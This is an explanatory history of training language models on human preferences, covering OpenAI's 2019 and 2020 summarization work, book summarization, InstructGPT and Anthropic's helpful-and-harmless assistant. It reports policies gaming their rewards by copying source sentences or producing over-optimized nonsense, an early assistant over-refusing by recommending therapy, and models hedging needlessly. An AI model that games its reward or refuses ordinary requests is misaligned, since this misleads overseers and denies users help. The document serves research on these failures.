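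The Atari experiments used about as many comparisons per game, but to train a network less than a ten-thousandth the size. The tasks are not strictly comparable, since a happy sentence may be easier to recognize than good play in a video game. Still, a network as large as GPT-2 could hardly have learned language from 5,000 comparisons, so nearly all of its language ability must have come from pretraining.

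Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained with the review classifier on 77 percent of excerpts, so "positive" in a product review evidently doesn't mean the same thing as "happy" in a story.

Hugging Face closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's original code on these tasks. However, it had to use similar data sets to replace parts of the original data that had been lost or corrupted.

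### Summaries that copy

The summarization tasks used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary after the abbreviation "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The policy took up to 500 tokens as input and generated up to 75. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on up to 60,000 choices without any human-written summaries, but they also tested a version that began with supervised fine-tuning on such summaries.

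The labelers preferred the summaries from the version without supervised fine-tuning to the human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. But they slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over that version's summaries for 55 percent of the posts and 60 percent of the articles.

The policy had also learned to copy sentences from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of sentences in each model's summaries that don't appear in the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each data set for statements the source didn't support.

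| Summaries by | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-2 without further training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after preference training | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

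Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but no instructions against copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before tuning, and the labelers' choices reinforced the habit. The tuned model did vary what it copied. It began 28 percent of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2 percent when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". This may not be a result of the labels, because GPT-2 also skipped such openings before tuning.

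Labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, even though the researchers thought the human-written ones were accurate and captured the overall message better. Some of the human-written Reddit summaries were poor, though; one reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers suspect that labelers wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it". Scale AI filtered out freelancers who often disagreed with a group of trusted labelers, but this would not have removed a shortcut that the trusted labelers also used.

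The training procedure worked as intended, fitting a reward model to the labelers' choices and finding a policy they liked. The mistake was in those choices, so a larger reward model or a stronger KL penalty would not have fixed it, and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that asking the same labelers to evaluate the result couldn't reveal the problem either. *ROUGE*, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gave a different ranking, with the version that combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training first, and preference training alone behind supervised fine-tuning.

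The labels were also noisy. Two researchers picked the same option out of four about 61 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for two labelers on the happiness task and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The policy trained on 60,000 choices lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60 percent of the Reddit posts, probably more because of differences between individual training runs than because the extra data did harm.

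### Labels before or during training

Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels both offline, only for the original model's texts, and online, during training. In the online version, the program retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained network, and paused the policy's training if labels were late.

Collecting labels online made no difference for the story tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 64 percent of the Reddit posts and 65 percent of the news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit.) The offline policy was also inaccurate more often. This resembles the result in Pong, where early clips alone were not enough, but the evidence is weaker because labels were too expensive to repeat the runs.

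Online collection was also difficult. A mistake in any part of the system stopped the rest, and labels had to come back within about half an hour. By the time anyone identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs, and the larger 2020 summarization study did so.

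### A reversed sign

In one experiment, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole objective, r − β × KL, gives −r + β × KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from normal language. But the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for that term, leaving −r − β × KL, so the policy learned to write the texts people would like least, but still in fluent English.

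The instructions for the happiness task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest that any labeler should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

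A reward model that has learned what people want also describes fairly well what they don't want, and a single sign error is enough to make training optimize for the latter. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the text close to normal language whatever the goal is, and in this case that made the result worse.

### Where the method came from

Three of the eight researchers, Christiano, Amodei and Brown, had also worked on the 2017 experiments, and much of the method came from that work. Other parts came from research on text and music.

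Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to a network that wrote melodies. The network had learned from 30,000 songs, but 63 percent of its notes belonged to excessive repetitions. *Sequence Tutor* trained it further with a reward based on rules of music theory and a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. The repetitions almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would get. The reward was written by hand, not learned from preferences. A 2019 follow-up applied the approach to people's implicit preferences in conversations.

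Earlier researchers had also trained text systems on human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues list work on translation and dialogue, and a summarization tool that learns from one user at a time. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, by Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), describes this tool. It has the same name as the 2012 robot algorithm, APRIL. A person compares summaries, the program learns to rank them, and reinforcement learning searches for the best one.

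Böhm, Gao, Gurevych and colleagues came closest to the OpenAI method. They first showed that existing measures were poor rewards, because more than half of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good were not good according to human raters. They then learned a reward from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.505 when they turned the ratings into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss, and 0.487 when they predicted the ratings directly, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE.

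They used the learned reward to train two summarization systems. In a test with five readers and 30 articles, one system got an average rating of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. Neither new system needed a KL penalty to stay fluent, because reinforcement learning only trained them to choose which sentences to take from the article. In one of them, a separate network then rephrased the chosen sentences, but the reward did not affect that network.

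Ziegler and colleagues call the work by Böhm and colleagues, which does not cite the Atari experiments, concurrent with their own, so at least two groups arrived at learned rewards for text by different routes. OpenAI's version was more general because its policy could generate any text, which is also why it needed the KL penalty. The training loop came from the 2017 work, but pretraining and the KL penalty, which made the loop usable for free text, came from elsewhere.

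## Summaries trained on human preferences, 2020

OpenAI returned to summarization in its next experiment, using larger models and paying much closer attention to the labelers, whose choices in the 2019 study had taught GPT-2 to copy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked mainly with Reddit posts and collected 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries. Six of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 study. The task was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveyed the post as faithfully as possible to someone who read only the summary.

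### Changes after 2019

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches between training runs, as the 2019 study had recommended. After each batch, they retrained the models on all the comparisons so far and used the new models to write summaries for the next batch. Working in batches left time to check the labelers' work and discuss it.

OpenAI's researchers hired about 80 contractors and, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one incentive to hurry. The researchers did the task themselves first and discussed their disagreements to establish a shared standard to teach.

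Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because someone who already knows the story can easily overlook an ambiguous sentence. They then read the post and marked on a 9-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement between labelers. The researchers also answered some of the questions themselves, discussed difficult cases with labelers in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed those who performed worst.

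Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time on pairs of summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model without preference training. Researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, and random answers would agree 50 percent of the time. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest. Taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the researchers usually collected only one answer per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

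The models were also larger, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters instead of GPT-2's 774 million. Before preference training, each model went through supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of 123,169 posts with the writers' own summaries. The fine-tuned version then served as the reference model for the KL penalty.

Finally, Stiennon and colleagues gave PPO's value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. In 2019 the value function had shared the policy's network. Its early predictions of the reward are poor, so training makes large corrections, and in a shared network these can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. Using a separate network required more computation, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

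### Win rates and length

Labelers preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters in 61 percent of comparisons. The figure was 43 percent for a model about ten times larger that was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and about 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model with preference training. When labelers rated overall quality on a 7-point scale, they gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the posters' summaries and 20 percent for those of a supervised model of the same size.

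Part of this advantage came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the policies ended up writing the longest ones allowed. To estimate the effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which corresponds to equal lengths, lowered the larger model's win rate from 70 to an estimated 65 percent, so length explains about a quarter of its lead over 50 percent.

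The reward model favored longer summaries even more strongly than people did. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 percent of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only about 63 percent of the time. To prevent this bias, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, told labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. In their data, length had no significant effect on judged quality.

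### From Reddit to news

The policies also summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, although the comparisons and fine-tuning had included no news. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 because the summaries differed too much in length to compare directly.

On news articles, the larger preference-trained model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, though its own summaries were about half as long. It did far better than models that had only learned to imitate Reddit summaries. After controlling for length, OpenAI found that labelers rated the model's summaries above the human-written ones. Pretraining had included news articles, so the writing style was not new to the model, but the preference for good summaries evidently carried over from Reddit posts to news.

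### The reward model compared with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from the least data to the most adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human.

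The reward model also picked up small differences in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent).

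ROUGE counts only the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. A version that counts single words gives "Anna left Tom" and "Tom left Anna" the same score, and a good summary that uses different words from the reference scores badly. Similarity to a reference is also a poor measure of quality once a policy writes better summaries than the references. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time when comparing summaries from supervised models. For summaries from the preference-trained model, its agreement fell to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance, while the reward model's was 62 percent.

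A metric also has to remain useful when a program searches for high scores. Stiennon and colleagues had a model write many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest (*best-of-N sampling*), using either ROUGE or the learned reward as the score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level than the quality of those chosen by the learned reward.

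### How far to optimize

The learned reward also had a limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against one reward model and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the reward model's scores into predicted preferences, which they could check against the labelers' answers.

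With a strong penalty, the policies improved according to both the labelers and the learned score. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference for their summaries kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference lagged and then fell. This was the first such curve for text, although the researchers measured it with an earlier version of their reward model. Later work on scaling laws examined how the point of decline depends on the reward model's size.

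One of OpenAI's examples is a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The summary from a heavily optimized policy begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an obscene request to change some "policy", which the post never mentions. Nobody had preferred summaries like this one, and the reward model's training data probably contained nothing similar, so its high score was an extrapolation.

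According to OpenAI, the policy's best summaries had a predicted reward similar to that of the top 1 percent of human-written ones. The policy's summaries with the highest predicted reward were therefore not its best.

### Were the summaries better than human ones?

OpenAI wrote that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance", despite their 70 percent win rate over human-written summaries. Reddit users had written those summaries as a line added to their own posts, often in a hurry and without trying to cover everything, and Wu and colleagues describe them as often poor. The human-written news summaries were also a weak standard of comparison. As in 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary, and this time the researchers checked the result and mostly agreed.

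*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows how much the choice of reference matters. Evaluators preferred summaries by InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model trained on preferences, to human-written ones only 35 percent of the time. The rate was 51 percent for a model trained on summaries that had been revised in response to only 100 pieces of written feedback. The models and references differed from those used in 2020, so these results don't directly test the 2020 claim.

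OpenAI's own labelers judged the summaries in the 2020 experiment, and they had been trained to apply the researchers' standard. The policy had also learned from that standard, while the Reddit users wrote their summaries without knowing it. The win rate therefore shows that training moved the policy towards what these labelers wanted, but readers with other priorities might choose differently.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) raises a further doubt about human ratings. Annotators rated summaries of 100 news articles in two ways, by how much they liked each summary without seeing the article and by how well it covered the article's important information. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.926, so reading the article seems to have made little difference. Annotators may have rated mostly how well a summary read, although well-written summaries may also have covered more. Annotators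 did not agree closely with each other on either rating. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it. Stiennon's labelers had more training and closer supervision, which may have reduced the problem.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether the labelers could have achieved as much by writing good summaries for the model to imitate. Wu and colleagues tested this on short passages from novels, with the same labelers writing and comparing summaries. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect, so their advantage per hour of work was even larger. Writing summaries seems to be the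 better use of labelers' time at first, and comparing them once the model can already write a decent summary.

### Summaries of whole books

A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute, but the labelers of Wu and colleagues needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Judging summaries of whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per answer. Wu and colleagues instead divided the task into pieces that a person could judge in minutes:

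1. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, typically around 200 of them.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats until a single summary remains, usually after three rounds of combining.

One model, a version of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters, did all of these steps. Its training followed the 2020 method, but labelers who judged a summary of summaries saw only the text the model had received, not the book.

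To test the result, two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to appear in the model's training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. They agreed on which model summary was better nearly 80 percent of the time. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 percent, but its average rating was far below that of the human summaries. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

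Some errors came from dividing books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model mistook this for a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. A labeler who sees only the passage cannot know this, and a labeler reviewing a higher-level summary sees only the mistaken summary of the passage. Similarly, a clue in a mystery novel may seem too minor to include in a summary until the last chapter shows that it matters, and by then the model can no longer recover it.

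Mistakes also built up from one level to the next, and labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on all levels was no better than training on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them. The last model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a programming error. They thought letting labelers check the original text when a summary was confusing might help, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they left this for later work.

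## General assistants trained on preferences, 2022

Summarization is a single task, so OpenAI's labelers could learn one standard for it. A general assistant, however, gets requests for stories, advice, computer code and help with things it should perhaps refuse. In 2022, two companies reported applying preference training to such open-ended requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, where Amodei and Brown from the 2017 experiments now worked, trained a model to hold conversations.

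### The three stages of InstructGPT

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

Most of the training prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. Because customers rarely phrased their GPT-3 prompts as instructions, labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. In the set used for the reward model, about 46 percent of customer prompts asked for new text and only 4 percent for summaries. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

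Training had the same three stages as in the 2020 summarization work:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned models answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and PPO trained them to score well on the reward model. This stage needed no new human labels.

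In the first stage, the researchers trained the models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The models were already overfitting after one pass, as measured by how well they predicted held-out answers, but further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

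### From one ranking to 36 comparisons

A labeler who ranks K answers produces one comparison for each pair, or K(K − 1)/2 comparisons in all. That is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

These comparisons overlap heavily. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds nothing. A ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could provide. Each answer also appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the network could be trained on the same answer in eight separate updates, and it overfitted within a single pass through the data.

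They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = −average over its pairs of ln σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so each term is the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. All the pairs from a ranking now contribute to the same update. This saves computation, because the network scores each of nine answers once and reuses those scores for all 36 pairs. Averaging over the pairs keeps a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

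### The objective with its pretraining term

In the third stage, the program maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first average is the reward with the KL penalty from the 2019 work, taken over customer prompts x and the policy π's answers y. The reference model ρ is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. The second average, weighted by γ, covers texts z from GPT-3's original training data and rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well.

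The researchers added this term because models trained without it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called such a drop in performance an *alignment tax* and worried that it would tempt developers to keep using untuned models.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. This is probably in part because the penalty only covers answers to customer prompts, which exercise few of the skills in those tests. The pretraining term worked better and had little effect on labelers' preferences. It reduced the declines on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but the models still scored below GPT-3 on translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD.

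Training the largest model with this objective took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3's pretraining had taken. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.)

### What each stage contributed

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training. These customers had written their prompts for an instruction-following model, which could have biased the comparison against GPT-3, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

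Raters will prefer almost any story to a reply that answers a story request with more story requests, so the result doesn't mean that the small model had more knowledge. GPT-3 did better when the prompt began with examples of instructions and good answers, which suggests that it already had some of the ability to follow instructions but needed to be shown how to use it.

The table shows how often labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to other versions of the 175-billion-parameter model.

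| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a large part of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues compared all the models with the fine-tuned one. From worst to best, the order was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples, the fine-tuned model and the preference-trained models. The table's figures for the middle two are in the opposite order, but their margins of error overlap. After preference training, labelers preferred the models' answers to the fine-tuned model's about three times out of four.

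The final model used 33,000 rankings in addition to the demonstrations, so the test did not compare equal amounts of labeling effort. Writing more answers might also have improved the model, though the experiment on passages from novels suggests that comparisons were a better use of the labelers' time by this point.

FLAN and T0 are collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. GPT-3 trained on about a million examples from either did slightly worse than GPT-3 trained on labelers' answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Both collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. But classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

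Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, help explain when training on comparisons is useful. They trained one set of models to imitate the better text in each pair and another to score the better text higher, then tested how well each could pick the better of two new texts. Models trained on comparisons did much better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries. The two methods performed about equally where an answer is either right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. Most requests to a general assistant have answers that vary in degree of quality. However, the experiment measured how well models recognize good answers, which is a different skill from writing them.

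### Truthfulness, toxicity and socks

On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The introduction to the InstructGPT paper reports that the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The results section, however, describes the improvement as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

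InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same number when given no such instruction, and far more when told to be toxic, because it had learned to follow even bad instructions. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but labelers liked its texts least, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or degenerate. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

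InstructGPT also had some new faults. It sometimes accepted a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, including one about refuelling the body. It also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model evidently learned to reward hedging in general.

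### Pretraining a reward model on public rankings

Anthropic's assistant began with a prompt instead of demonstrations. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 imaginary conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these 4,600 words before every request, which was enough to make a pretrained model behave like that assistant. To avoid processing the prompt each time, they used *context distillation*, which trains the model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. The resulting model, with 52 billion parameters, was the starting point for preference training.

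Good human comparisons are expensive to collect, but rough ones are plentiful online. Askell and colleagues collected millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reversed as vandalism. They trained their reward models first to predict text, then on these public pairs, and finally on a small set of comparisons for the actual task.

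Public rankings reflect what is popular on a website, which may have little to do with what makes a good assistant. A model that has learned a detailed ranking of Reddit comments may have to unlearn it. The researchers therefore replaced each pair in which A ranked above B with two new pairs:

"GOOD: A" is better than "BAD: A"

"BAD: B" is better than "GOOD: B"

Each new pair contains the same text twice with different labels, so the model has to learn which label fits. It can learn features that distinguish good texts from bad ones without having to learn a ranking of all texts. With 500 pairs for the final task, this version was on average 5 percentage points more accurate than direct training on the rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. An experiment on artificial data also seemed to support the explanation about unlearning.

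Models with more than about a billion parameters were substantially more accurate after 500 comparisons if they had first been pretrained on the public pairs. Smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 comparisons the gain for large models was smaller, as one would expect if the public data mainly replaces labels that could have been bought. The final tasks included summaries, everyday events and ethical judgments, so the pretraining could help even when the task did not resemble Stack Exchange.

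### Separate comparisons for help and harm

Bai and colleagues used this pretraining and then collected two sets of comparisons. In both, a crowdworker chatted with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The reward model then learned to prefer the reply they had not picked.

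| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The model after context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Preference-trained models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The two goals conflict. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the sets often call for opposite choices. For example, a model trained to score the more helpful reply higher will also score the better plan for the bank robbery higher.

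Training the reward model on a mixture of both sets largely solved this, especially for large models, which may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion.

The policies were harder to get right, and several early ones recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. They had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, because a refusal is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score on any provocative prompt, while a helpful answer has to be different for each prompt.

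The researchers blamed part of the problem on how they had collected the data. Because workers always picked the more harmful reply, the conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few good responses to persistent users. The model learned what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request was harmful or talk the person out of it, a skill Bai and colleagues compare to a hostage negotiator's. They partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, and recommended that others let workers choose the better reply, although some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour.

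The final models trained on both sets were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than those trained only to be helpful. Workers still preferred the helpfulness-only models when judging helpfulness alone.

OpenAI left the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness mostly unresolved. Its labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the final models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

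### Weekly updates

Bai and colleagues used their best policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks to keep the reward model reliable as the policy improved. Preference training tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they gave the workers several versions of the model at once.

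Better replies were harder to compare. The final reward model predicted 74 percent of choices between replies from the original model, 70 percent when the replies were the best of several, and 67 percent when they came from the updated policies.

To test the method, the researchers trained two policies for helpfulness only, one on 44,000 comparisons from the original model and the other on 44,000 drawn equally from all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with the results in Pong and in the 2019 summaries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the second policy's data came from choosing the best of several replies. The workers had probably also improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been better.

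Anthropic found almost no alignment tax in its larger models. Without examples in the prompt, its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most standard tests after preference training, while its small models did worse. The two companies mostly used different tests, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. InstructGPT's scores dropped most notably on four tests. Anthropic reported results on only one of them, HellaSwag, where OpenAI's pretraining term reversed the drop. The other three test reading comprehension and translation.

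### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test checked whether they could recognize harmful texts and respond carefully to sensitive ones, and whether they agreed with the researchers. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a chat room.

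Anthropic got about 80 percent of its data from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from workers on Upwork. It selected people for the quality of their writing rather than the quality of their choices, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data.

OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and contributed no training data, agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. At Anthropic, workers and researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Looser instructions may explain part of the difference, but the figures measure different things, and the Anthropic researchers suspected that their sample of 320 comparisons was unusually difficult.

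Disagreement limits how well any reward model can do. If two labelers agree on 73 percent of pairs, even a perfect model of the group can predict one person's choices only 73 to 84 percent of the time. The limit is 73 percent if the labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84 percent if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their labelers at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by those labelers and 69.6 percent of choices by the rest.

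### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer a direct answer to a question and 40 percent prefer a cautious one. The Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 between the two scores, which accurately describes the group. The policy is then trained to maximize its score, subject to a KL penalty. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives the direct answer 60 percent of the time with a penalty of β = 1, and 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, at which the cautious answer would disappear. Training usually stops short of this optimum but moves the policy toward it, so a modest majority of labelers can determine nearly every answer.

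The comparisons also don't show whether labelers have opposing preferences or share a weak one. Six in ten may always want the direct answer while the other four never do, or all of them may slightly prefer it and answer inconsistently. The policy disappoints the same people every time in the first case and nobody very much in the second. OpenAI usually collected only one labeler's judgment of each comparison, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. A reward model fitted to pooled answers also gives people influence in proportion to how many answers they contribute, so Anthropic's 20 busiest workers counted for far more than the rest.

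Another criticism is that phrases like "human preferences" don't specify whose preferences they are. Ouyang and colleagues make much the same argument about their own model, which reflects the preferences of the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and some customers may have wanted users to spend more time on a platform than was good for the users.

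When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, Anthropic's assistant said it had no opinion, then said that they should under US law and cited American public support, although the user hadn't mentioned the United States. Bai and colleagues think this focus on the US probably came from training in English by US-based workers.

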